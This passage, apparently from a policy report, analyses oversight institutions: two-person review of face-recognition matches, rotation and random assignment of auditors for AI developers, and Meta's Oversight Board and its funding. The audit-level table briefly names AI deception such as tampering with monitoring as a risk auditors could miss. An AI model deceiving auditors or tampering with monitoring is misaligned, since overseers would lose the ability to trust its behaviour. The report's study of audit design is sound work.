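If one checker in ten would take a bribe, and each checker's honesty is independent of their partner's, both would take it in 1% of pairs and at least one would in 19%. Because a confirmation needs both checkers and a rejection needs only one, the rule makes a false confirmation harder to buy but a false rejection easier. This could be a serious weakness at a border, where a smuggler would pay a lot for a guard to ignore a true match. Having a third person review a random sample of rejected matches would be a cheap remedy. If both checkers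 work for a security manager who wants more people turned away, the second checker also adds little protection.

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, formally define what it means for several parties to keep each other in check. They had teams of AI agents in mind, but the mathematics applies to people too. An agent is *responsible* for a harmful outcome if, at some point in the process, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever everyone else did. A process has *k-oversight* if, for every harmful outcome, at least *k* agents are responsible.

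In their example, six factories take turns to dump waste into three lakes. Each factory can reach two lakes, and four factories can reach each lake. The fish in a lake die only if all four dump there. If one agent controls all six factories, only that agent is responsible when fish die. If one agent controls the first three and another controls the last three, either can save every lake by spreading its own waste evenly, so both are responsible if any fish die. Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever some division of control achieves *k*-oversight, a division among *k* agents can too, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding one. Oversight by *k* + 1 agents protects against *k* agents who collude. Some processes cannot be divided in this way.

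By this definition, the double veto gives two-oversight against false confirmations. If a steward turns away an innocent fan, both checkers are responsible because either could have prevented it by saying no. The theorem also means that reaching this level doesn't require more people. Majority voting does worse. If three checkers vote in turn and the first two wrongly confirm a match, nobody counts as responsible, because none of them could have guaranteed a different result alone. The double veto has the same gap when the first checker wrongly rejects a true match, because she could not have forced her colleague to confirm it.

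Responsibility in this sense requires only what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. A checker who can reject a match counts as fully responsible even if she can't tell the two faces apart or always copies her colleague. A deployer can therefore have two-person oversight on paper while one person makes the decisions in practice.

### What to measure

The records the Act requires will not show whether two people each judged a match. The system must be able to log when someone used it, which database it searched, which images led to a match and who took part in the verification, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. This minimum does not include what each person decided, in what order or how long they took, so an inspector could confirm only that two people were involved in every match.

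*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that compliance tests will range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist for the two-person rule would count the checkers' names. A better test need not cost much more, because the checkers already answer yes or no for every alert. The system only has to store each checker's answer before showing them the other's.

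The stadium could then run a planted-error test with known false matches. Suppose it plants 200, and each checker wrongly confirms 40. If their errors were independent, both would confirm about 8 of the same false matches. If both confirm 24, the correlation is about 0.5, and the second checker catches 40% of the first's mistakes instead of 80%. The test should also include known true matches, to measure how many of them the two-person rule wrongly rejects.

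A deployer with more staff can use He and colleagues' method. If ten employees separately judge the same alerts, the deployer can combine their answers into 45 pairs and find which pairs share the fewest mistakes.

Everyday records can also reveal a problem. Independent checkers with the error rates in the stadium example should agree on about 69% of alerts. If the log shows 98% agreement, either they are much better than the stadium thought or one is following the other. To find out which, the stadium can have the same two people check some old alerts in separate rooms. If they agree much less often, the second checker has been copying, and hiding the first checker's answer from the second should help. If they still make the same mistakes, the images are probably misleading both of them, and the stadium would do better to ask the man at the turnstile for identification than to show his photograph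 to a third person.

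## Rotating the auditors of AI developers

Unlike checkers on a company's staff, an outside auditor doesn't answer to the company's managers, but it wants the company to hire it again. Term limits are the traditional remedy, and Laux expects them to make auditors more independent but less experienced.

### How a client captures its auditor

Suppose an AI developer pays a firm $1 million a year for a safety audit, of which $200,000 is profit. Each year there is a 90% chance that the developer will hire the firm again. The firm can then expect nine more years of work (0.9 ÷ 0.1) and $1.8 million in future profit. If a harsh report would lose it the client, writing one would cost the firm that expected $1.8 million.

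A five-year limit reduces the future profit the firm could lose, but mostly towards the end. The firm still has about $620,000 to protect in its first year and $180,000 in its fourth, and by the fifth it has no reappointment to lose.

The client may also buy other services from its auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore risked losing more than the audit fee, and it could have ended up auditing work that its own consultants had helped design.

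AI evaluators often depend on developers for access as well as money. They can't test an unreleased model unless the developer lets them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could jeopardise their access to the next one. This risk applies even to an evaluator funded entirely by donations.

Overseers who work for the company are even more dependent on it. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees certify parts of the 737 MAX on its behalf. In internal surveys that Brundage and colleagues cite, 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

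### Replacing the person, the firm or the client's choice

In financial auditing, a partner of the audit firm leads the work and signs the audit report. Replacing the partner breaks up friendships with the client and brings in someone who didn't approve last year's accounts. But the firm keeps the client and decides what the new partner earns. In the example above, the firm would still have $1.8 million at stake.

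Replacing the whole audit firm limits how long it can earn fees from one developer. But as long as developers choose the next firm, a reputation for leniency still helps a firm win clients. Removing that incentive requires taking the choice away from developers as well.

Existing limits vary a lot between fields. The financial rules in the table come from the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act and the regulations under it, and from the EU's 2014 regulation on auditing listed companies, banks and insurers. The EU's Medical Device Regulation sets the limit for lead auditors at notified bodies. The last row covers inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants.

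| Who has to move on | Usual maximum | Wait before returning |
|---|---|---|
| Lead and reviewing audit partners, US | 5 years | 5 years |
| Audit firm, US | No limit | – |
| Key audit partners, EU | 7 years | 3 years |
| Audit firm, EU | 10 years; countries may allow 20 after a public tender or 24 for joint audits | 4 years |
| Lead auditor of a medical device manufacturer, EU | 3 consecutive years | Not specified |
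| Resident nuclear inspector, US | 7 years at one plant | – |

Nuclear plants don't choose their inspectors or pay them directly. Plants pay fees to the commission, which employs the inspectors and decides where they work. The commission still moves inspectors between plants, because someone who spends every working day at a plant can come to see its problems the way its staff do. Auditors have no financial reason to be lenient when the client doesn't choose them, but they can still become lenient through familiarity with its staff.

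### Evidence from accountants and a bribery game

AI auditing is too new to show whether rotation works, so the best evidence comes from older fields. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that examine how AI systems interact with other components and their surroundings. Nearly two thirds proposed a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one. Davis and colleagues also note that many so-called AI audits lack independent oversight.

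Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, followed audit partners at US listed companies through their five-year terms, using data from the regulator that inspects their work. If partners became more captured over time, audit quality should have fallen towards the end of the term and recovered under the successor. On average, they found no such decline and little benefit from a fresh look. Audit hours fell and fees rose over a partner's term, so a new partner's audit took more work.

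Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) reached a more favourable result in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* They had unusual data from China that showed companies' accounts before and after auditors corrected them. Auditors required corrections more often in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation, and again in the new partner's first year. A partner who knows that a successor will soon go through the files has good reason to fix any problems first, so rotation may improve the departing partner's work.

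The two studies used different measures in different countries, so they don't directly contradict each other. But neither provides much evidence about replacing audit firms, because the firm could keep its client in both cases.

Rotation worked better in a laboratory test of bribery. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004), the economist Klaus Abbink had one participant play a company and another play an official. The company could send money to the official, who could accept it and then choose an option that benefited the company at the other participants' expense. Some pairs stayed together throughout, while other participants changed partners every round. Changing partners cut bribes by almost half and the harmful decisions by about two thirds.

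The likely reason is that bribery depends on trust. A company that bribes an official can't sue if he takes the money and does nothing, so it has to learn from experience that he will return the favour. Officials in Abbink's experiment moved on after every decision, whereas a five-year term leaves plenty of time to build that trust. An auditor who wants another contract doesn't even need a secret agreement with the client, because both sides already know that a favourable report could help him get it. Abbink's result is therefore better evidence for frequently changing who handles a case than for replacing an audit firm every decade.

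### The trial in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that changed who chose and paid the auditors. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to submit environmental audits, and each plant hired its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups.

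One group carried on as before. For the other, they made several changes at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Other technicians rechecked a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but according to independent measurements, 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit. Unskilled auditors would have made mistakes in both directions, so this pattern indicates a problem with the auditors' incentives rather than their skill.

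Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. The reduction matters more to people living nearby, because an accurate report does little for them if the plant keeps polluting as much as before.

Because the changes were introduced together, nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have been enough, or the rechecks might have produced most of the effect by making false readings risky. A government that copied only the cheapest part might not get the same results.

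The trial's audits were also easier to check than AI audits, because a technician could hold a probe in the same chimney and get a number to compare with the limit. Two competent AI auditors could test the same model for dangerous capabilities and disagree because they asked it different questions. Rechecking would still expose an auditor who invented a result, but it would give much weaker evidence against one who chose easy tests.

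### What a newcomer doesn't know

The US Government Accountability Office surveyed audit firms and their clients for its 2003 report *Public Accounting Firms*. Most large audit firms estimated that the first year with a new client cost over 20% more than later years, and many respondents feared that a new auditor would be more likely to miss something. The audit firms had an interest in keeping their clients, so this is weak evidence about the size of the problem. But the extra hours that Gipper and colleagues measured suggest the problem is real, even when only the partner changes.

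A new auditor's unfamiliarity with the company is probably a bigger problem in AI than in finance. Financial accounts follow standards that a new auditor already knows, whereas Brundage and colleagues describe standards for assessing the most advanced AI as nascent. Developers also change their systems often, so a new auditor may spend months learning about a model that the company is about to replace.

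Replacements are scarce too. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI. Among the non-profits, METR had about 21–50 employees and Apollo Research about 15–20. The non-profits also specialise. Apollo mainly tests whether models deceive people, while SecureBio studies biological risks. A developer that had to replace Apollo with SecureBio would get a fresh look at different risks but might lose its only competent check on deception.

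One compromise would be to rotate the lead auditor, who decides what the evidence means and signs the report, but let technical specialists stay longer because their knowledge is the scarcest. Specialists who have worked with the developer for ten years could then end up making the new lead's decisions, so the lead would need the power to replace them.

### Choosing the auditor for the developer

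Random assignment and pooled payment could provide much of the independence that rotation does, with less turnover. A regulator could keep a list of qualified firms, draw one at random for each developer, and pay the auditors from a fund that every developer pays into. The regulator could then leave a good firm in place for six years, because the developer could not renew or end the firm's contract.

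Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Illinois, for example, requires audits only of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million audit would cost a company just above that threshold 0.2% of its revenue.

Matching auditors to developers would be harder. A fully random draw might send a specialist in biological weapons to assess cybersecurity, so the regulator would have to draw from firms with the right skills, and for some subjects there may be only two. Developers would also have legitimate objections to some firms, such as one that worked for a competitor. The regulator could let them object for stated reasons, but an unlimited right to object would in effect let developers choose their auditors again.

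An assigned auditor also needs a legal right to see the evidence. Otherwise the developer could reward a friendly auditor with quick answers and make a strict one wait. Assigning auditors moves some of the risk to the regulator, which could favour the companies or be short of money.

Even so, this looks like a better place to start than frequent rotation of firms. It removes the incentive that the Gujarat trial targeted, without losing an auditor's knowledge every few years. A long limit for the lead auditor, perhaps similar to the seven years for nuclear inspectors, would still be sensible because an auditor can become too familiar with a developer regardless of who pays.

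### The proposal for frontier AI audits

Brundage and colleagues propose a system of private auditors under public oversight for *frontier AI*, defined as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how far outsiders can rely on an audit. Some of the contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and similar organisations, which could gain work if governments or companies adopted the proposal.

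| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, selected documents and key staff | Differences between the documents and what staff really do |
| AAL-2 | Months or longer | Some of the system's internal workings, training logs, decision records and staff in several departments | Training runs that the company keeps secret |
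| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Completely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels would cost several million dollars a year and are not yet feasible.

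The proposal does not limit how long an auditor may serve the same developer. At AAL-3, it calls for a lead auditor who stays for several years. That helps the auditor understand the company, but it also allows the closest relationship between them at a level where the auditor is supposed to detect concealment. Brundage and colleagues partly compensate by requiring that somebody other than the developer pay for AAL-3 audits. At AAL-4, several independently selected teams would examine the company, so a team that lost its independence would have less influence.

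At the lower levels, where the developer may still pay, other safeguards matter more. One is a *cooling-off period*, a wait before someone may move from an AI company to its auditor or the other way round. This addresses a kind of capture that rotation can miss, since an auditor in her last year who can't be reappointed may still hope for a job at the company. Brundage and colleagues don't specify how long the wait should be. They suggest that former employees could do narrow technical work under an independent lead if a long wait would exclude too many experts.

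Auditors would also have to disclose their financial ties. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the developer, and other team members would have to declare theirs. Audit firms should avoid depending heavily on one client. Other fields often set the threshold for such dependence at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that this would suit such a small market. At 10%, a firm that charges $1 million for an audit would need $10 million in total fees, which is a lot for an organisation with 20 employees.

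An accreditation programme would test whether auditors have basic skills in AI, auditing and ethics, with additional certificates in subjects such as biosecurity. An "auditor of auditors" would oversee them, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US listed companies. The new body would set standards, fine bad auditors and withdraw their accreditation. It could test an audit by having another team repeat it with the same access.

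This would make lenient audits riskier but would not end them. Brundage and colleagues report that the accounting board's own inspections have repeatedly found careless and box-ticking audits. They also worry that industry or a single government could capture the new body, so they propose several sources of funding, board members from outside AI and auditing, and a role for several governments in appointing and removing the board.

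It is still an open question who should pay the auditors. Options include insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. Insurers have a particularly good reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues don't endorse any of these options yet and ask for more research, with progress by the end of 2026.

### Who controls the auditor under the EU AI Act

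Under the EU AI Act, a company that builds a face recognition system for a stadium may have to get it assessed by an outside auditor, called a notified body. The company can choose any notified body authorised for such systems, and pays for the assessment. If it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, it may assess the system itself. Providers of most other high-risk software, including recruitment tools, always assess their own systems, so there is no outside auditor to rotate.

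In this part of the market, a national authority approves and monitors each auditor, known as a notified body, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Certificates for systems such as face recognition last up to four years, and the same notified body may then renew them. The Act sets no maximum term for the body or its lead auditor.

This arrangement has two exceptions. If the face recognition system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority replaces the notified body, so the provider can't choose a lenient assessor. If the AI is part of a medical device, like some tools that read head scans, the assessment follows the medical device rules, under which the lead auditor should normally leave after three years. A company that makes both kinds of software could therefore have to accept a new lead auditor for its medical product while keeping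 the same one indefinitely for its face recognition product.

### Illinois and California

Illinois is the only US state to require independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the frontier AI laws of California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

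Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year, starting in 2028, to check whether they have complied with the law's safety requirements. These include publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety.

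The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the audit's results. Under these rules, a developer may not offer a bonus for a good report, but it can still hire a different auditor after a bad one. The ban on financial interests presumably doesn't cover an auditor's hope of another contract, because otherwise almost any paid auditor would violate it.

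The audit provisions set no maximum term and don't require a state agency to approve the auditor, repeat its work or remove it. In practice, the developer can remove the auditor by not hiring it again. Annual appointments make the auditor more dependent on the developer if the developer decides on the renewal, because the auditor has to please it every year. An auditor with a fixed five-year contract could write four critical reports before having to worry about its next appointment.

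The law is stronger on access and disclosure. Auditors may see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Their report must

- describe any material failures to comply;
- assess the company's internal controls;
- explain the audit's methods;
- name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor's signature is required. Brundage and colleagues cite research from financial auditing in which a signature requirement improved results, so this may matter more than it seems.

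The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also get a redacted copy. The redactions make it hard for these officials to judge the auditor, because the missing passages may contain the evidence behind its conclusions. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, the auditor would at least confirm that the public summary was fair.

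AB 1405, one of two California bills from 2025 that dealt with auditors more directly, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct. A public register would make it easier to trace a bad auditor from one client to the next, but clients would still choose and pay their auditors.

The 2025 version of SB 813 would let the attorney general authorise private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits over harm their AI caused. Each authorisation would last three years, and the attorney general could renew it or withdraw it early. This arrangement is closer to Laux's periodic mandate than anything in the Illinois law, because a public official decides whether the overseer may continue. But developers could choose among the authorised organisations.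 An organisation with low standards might attract many clients for three years before the attorney general noticed, and those clients would have legal protection in the meantime.

### Measuring a change of auditor

The simplest way to test whether rotation helps is to compare an auditor's last findings with its successor's first. If the new auditor reports many more problems, the old one may have been overlooking them. But the new auditor may have raised false alarms because it didn't understand the system, or the developer may have released a riskier model in the meantime.

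Finding out when each problem began would help to separate these explanations. Suppose a new auditor discovers that staff have been skipping a safety test for three years. The old auditor should have found this, and its working papers may show whether it did. If the papers don't mention the test, the old auditor probably lacked skill or didn't look. If they mention it but the final report doesn't, somebody should ask why. A problem that began after the old auditor left isn't evidence about the quality of its work.

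To detect false alarms, a third team could recheck some of the findings without knowing which auditor had made them. It should also check a few areas where neither auditor found anything, because two captured auditors in a row would produce reassuringly similar reports.

The effect of rotation should be measured against audits from before the departing auditor's final year, because Lennox and colleagues found that departing audit partners also became stricter in that year. Suppose an AI auditor reports five problems in a normal year and ten in its final year, and its successor then reports ten. Comparing only the last two audits would suggest that rotation had no effect, even though findings had doubled from the normal level.

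Researchers can learn little about rotation from a single change of auditor. If audits of one developer usually produce about ten findings, a rise to 15 could easily be chance, because two such audits typically differ by about five. Across eight developers, a rise from 80 findings to 120 would be much harder to explain by chance, because the typical random difference would be about 14. The developers should change auditors in different years, so that researchers can compare those that have a new auditor with those that don't. Otherwise, a new law or a change in technology could be mistaken for an effect of rotation.

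Illinois will produce some of the necessary data even without a rotation rule. Its audit reports will show who did each audit and how, so researchers can identify changes of auditor once the second round of reports is out. However, a developer that replaces its auditor voluntarily may be looking for a more lenient one. In that case the number of findings would fall after the change, but this would not show that compulsory rotation has the same effect. The state could learn much more by choosing a few developers at random each year and assigning them new auditors.

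## Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board combines several of Laux's safeguards in one institution. Its members serve fixed terms, decide cases in panels and hear appeals from users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads. They review Meta's *content moderation*, the decisions about which posts may stay online. Software increasingly makes these decisions. The board has produced several years of results that can be examined, unlike the new schemes for auditing AI developers.

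### Members, panels and the full board

Meta picked the board's first co-chairs and then chose the other founding members with them. Today a committee of the board looks for candidates, the whole board votes on each one, and the trustees of a separate trust formally appoint those who win a majority. Meta can still suggest candidates. The charter of the Oversight Board (2023) allows 11 to 40 members, who serve at most three terms of three years each.

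According to the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), the trustees renew the term of any member who wants to stay and has fulfilled her contract, so in practice the limit is closer to nine years than three. This is good for independence, because members don't have to win anyone's favour to keep their seats, but it brings in new people slowly. The trustees can remove a member early only for breaking the code of conduct, never for her decisions about content, and her pay doesn't depend on those decisions either.

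Users can appeal to the board only after losing an appeal within Meta, and they have 15 days to do so. A committee of board members selects the cases. For an ordinary case, the staff draw five available members at random, including at least one from the region most affected. The board doesn't publish their names, which makes them harder to pressure but also prevents the public from holding individual members to account for their votes. The five try to reach a consensus. If they can't, three votes are enough to decide the case, and nobody may abstain.

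The other members then see the draft ruling. If a majority of the whole board objects, a new panel hears the case again. On a board of 20, for example, three members could decide a case, and 11 would have to object to reopen it. The full board cannot replace a panel's ruling with its own. It also doesn't vote on urgent cases, or on *summary decisions*, in which Meta has already admitted its mistake.

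Panellists from different regions may share fewer mistakes than two colleagues who work side by side, but they talk before they decide, which can make their judgments less independent. The board could test how much the outcome depends on who is on the panel by giving the same case to two randomly drawn panels. If the two often disagreed, users would have good reason to think their result was partly luck.

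### What Meta has to obey

The board can order Meta to restore a post, remove it or cover it with a warning screen. Meta must comply within seven days unless doing so could break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but only has to act on them if it decides it has the technical and operational capacity.

The board's wider proposals are only advice. Panels can attach recommendations to their rulings, and Meta can ask the board for an opinion on a general policy. Meta must respond publicly to recommendations within 60 days, but it can refuse them.

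The board also judges posts by Meta's own rules and values, with special attention to human rights norms on free expression. Meta can therefore keep a rule after losing a case, or change the rule to win future cases. In early 2025, Meta scaled back fact-checking in the US and loosened several rules. For example, it dropped restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). The board criticised the overhaul in April and made 17 recommendations, but could not reverse it.

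### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers beating someone on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it. The post had been viewed three times, and no user had reported it.

The software had matched the cartoon with an image in a *Media Matching Service bank*. These banks contain images that human reviewers have judged to break Meta's rules. The system converts each image into a string of data, called a hash, and uses it to find copies, which it can delete automatically. Somebody had mistakenly put the cartoon in a bank for criminal organisations.

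Meta told the board that two reviewers had to agree before an image could enter this bank, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). Either both reviewers made the same mistake or someone didn't follow the rule. The software then repeated the mistake across Facebook.

The user appealed to Meta, which had removed the cartoon under its policy on dangerous organisations. Meta kept it offline, but now cited its policy on incitement to violence. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

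Users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon and won 210 times. But each successful appeal restored only one post, and the image stayed in the bank. Meta's reviewers were in much the same position as a radiologist who keeps correcting the same AI error but can't suspend the tool. The successful appeals triggered an automatic alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later the company still had not removed the image.

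The Colombian user was apparently one of the five who lost their appeals, and could therefore go to the board. After the board selected the case, Meta reviewed the post again, restored it and reversed all the other removals, along with the penalties on users' accounts. The post had been down for about a month. The board issued its formal ruling later, in September 2022.

This was a success for second-degree oversight, because one case exposed a fault that 210 successful appeals had not fixed. But it depended on the board choosing this case from a very large number of others. If Meta's reviewers had granted all 215 appeals, none of these users would have had a reason to go to the board, and the image might have stayed in the bank for much longer.

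The case also shows how much the board depends on Meta for information. Meta fully answered 24 of the board's 26 questions and partially answered the other two, including one about the banks' error rates. Meta also barred the board from publishing how many copies of the cartoon the software had removed, so outsiders can't tell what share of the removals led to the 215 appeals.

The board made three recommendations, and Meta's response to them was mixed, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*:

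- **Re-examine images whose removal users often appeal successfully.** Meta agreed in part. It expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action against an image after a few successful appeals so that someone can check it again.
- **Limit how long a wrongly banked image can stay in the bank.** Meta said that some banks flagged such images within 48 hours, but that the time limits would continue to differ between banks.
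- **Publish the banks' error rates for each policy.** Meta refused. It argued that figures for one part of a larger system would be misleading, because a later step might correct an earlier error.

Meta's last argument is somewhat persuasive, but in this case the later step was an appeal, which helped only people who complained. Meta could have published the error rate both before and after appeals.

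Meta could easily test the circuit breaker without removing any real user's post. It could put a newly drawn, harmless picture in a bank, post copies from test accounts, appeal against the removals and time how long the picture stayed in the bank. The board could ask for this test every year.

### Half a million appeals and 65 decisions

In 2024 the board received 558,235 appeals, a third more than in 2023, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). It issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. Of the decisions, 32 were standard, 31 were summary and two were urgent. The board works more like a supreme court than a complaints office because it looks for cases that can guide many later ones.

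Meta had already reversed itself in the 31 summary cases, so it had admitted a mistake in at least 48% of the cases the board decided that year. This share doesn't show how often Meta gets decisions wrong overall, because the cases came from people who were annoyed enough to appeal twice, and the board then picked the ones it considered most important.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a very different figure, estimating that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Both figures can be correct, because Meta divides its mistakes by hundreds of billions of items, most of which nobody would consider removing. If users posted 200 billion items, an error rate of 0.1% would mean 200 million wrongful removals. The figure also doesn't show what share of removals were wrong or how much harmful content Meta left online.

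Estimating how often Meta makes mistakes requires an independent random sample, which neither the board's cases nor Meta's percentage can replace. The board could draw 1,000 removals at random, including ones that nobody appealed, and have trained reviewers judge them without seeing Meta's reasons. If 100 were wrong, the true share of wrongful removals would probably be between 8% and 12%. To estimate how many harmful posts Meta had missed, the board would need a separate sample of posts still online. Five-member panels are too slow to review whole samples, but they could decide the cases on which the reviewers disagreed.

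### Who counts the recommendations

A single recommendation can affect millions of posts, so the board's influence depends heavily on whether Meta follows its advice. According to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. Estimates of the share it has followed differ by source and by what each source counts.

| Who counted, and when | What they counted | Share |
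|---|---|---|
| Meta, December 2025 | Meta has committed to it or is exploring whether it is feasible | 80% of 326 |
| Board, August 2025 | Implemented, in progress, or Meta says it already does this | 74% of 317 |
| Board, August 2025 | Published information shows at least partial implementation | 34% of 317 |
| Board, August 2025 | Published information shows full implementation | 19% of 317 |

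Readers can easily confuse these figures. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reported that Meta had implemented about 75% of the recommendations, although the published evidence showed full or partial implementation of only about a third. By August 2025, Meta had declined 12 recommendations after exploring their feasibility and another 34 outright, and had omitted or reframed 26.

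The board insists on published proof, which is better than relying on Meta's word. In another 47 cases, Meta reported that it had done the work or was already doing it, but published nothing to show it. However, the board also has an interest in looking influential, which helps justify its budget. A third party with access to Meta's systems would be a more credible judge.

Some of the changes reached many people. On the Board's recommendation, Meta now lets users avoid a penalty for a first minor violation by completing an educational exercise. Nearly 3 million people started it within about three months, and most finished. This shows that Meta acted on the advice, but not whether those users broke fewer rules afterwards.

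The board also persuaded Meta to relax its ban on using the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", for people Meta considers dangerous. The board's data team found that the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word was 19.5% higher after the change. The increase is consistent with people speaking more freely, but the comparison had no control group, and news in those months could also have affected how often people used the word.

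In its five-year report, the board admitted to "frustrations and moments when hoped-for impact did not materialize", Dawn reported in December 2025.

### The trust and the money

When Meta was still called Facebook, it set up a trust to stand between itself and the board. Most of the people it consulted thought this could help protect the board's independence, according to Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019). Meta pays money into the trust and can't take it back. The trust owns a company that pays the board's members and staff. Meta appoints the trustees, but they have no say in the board's cases.

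Meta initially gave the board $130 million and added $150 million in 2022. Accounts of the next payment differ. The board's annual report mentions a $30 million contribution in 2024 to fund its work through 2027, while Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) describes a commitment of at least $30 million a year for three years.

In spring 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly and signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. According to its unnamed sources, Meta had told board members that it might stop funding the board after 2028, and staff expected another round of layoffs. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. However, according to Tech Brew's summary of Platformer's report, *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”*,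 ending all funding was not Meta's "preferred option".

In May, the board announced that Meta had committed enough money to keep it running through 2028. The board didn't disclose the amount, but MediaPost put it at $13 million, less than half of the $30 million a year that Reuters had reported. techyes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026) points out that the new money doesn't necessarily change any plan to stop after 2028.

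An irrevocable trust protects only the money Meta has already paid. Under the bylaws, Meta had to fund the trust for at least six years in advance, and it uses the trust's annual reports to decide how much to give next. The board therefore depends on Meta for future funding, much as an auditor depends on its client to rehire it. To spend $30 million a year indefinitely without more money from Meta, the trust would need about $750 million, assuming its investments earn 4% a year above inflation.

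Other clients would also make the board less dependent on Meta. The board has sought to work with AI companies, but Meta has not moved forward with the idea, according to Tolomia's *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (2026). The board's governing documents would have to change first, and nobody can amend the charter without Meta's agreement. Meta may therefore be able to cut the board's income and stop it from earning money elsewhere.

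A board spokesperson said in May that discussions with Meta about AI governance were continuing and that "no decisions have been made about the Board's future". One option, according to Platformer, is for the trust to create a new body that would work for other technology companies. For now, the board promises only to share its lessons with AI developers, co-chair Paolo Carozza says in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*.

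### Secure members and an insecure budget

Meta argues in *Oversight Board Facts* that the board is independent because its members make their own decisions even if Meta disagrees, Meta can't fire them, and none of them has ever worked for the company. Stephen Neal, who chairs the trust, says in the board's annual report that the board remains independent of Meta and of Meta's financial support.

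Despite these protections, Meta could weaken the board without removing anyone by cutting its budget. The board would then have fewer staff to prepare cases and might have to shrink towards the minimum of 11 members. The remaining members could still vote freely, but the board would decide fewer cases and have less time to check whether Meta had followed its advice.

The board's criticism of Meta in April 2025 is good evidence that Meta has not captured it. The cuts the following year don't prove that Meta was retaliating. Platformer links them to the cost of Meta's AI infrastructure and notes that the company has been moving safety work from people to automated systems. The board's members may not know the real reason either, and just suspecting retaliation could make some of them more cautious.

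Since a change in 2025, the co-chairs have sat with the trustees among the managers who approve the board's budget. They also take turns leading the committee that selects cases. This probably makes the board easier to run, but it means that people who help decide which of Meta's mistakes to examine must also worry about whether the board can pay its staff.

This kind of pressure would probably affect which cases the board chose before it affected its rulings. A cautious board could still rule against Meta often if it chose mistakes that were easy for Meta to fix. To detect this, outside experts could review the same appeals as the board each year and select the cases they considered most important. If the board increasingly avoided those cases when its funding was under discussion, the public would have reason to worry.

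### Dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act

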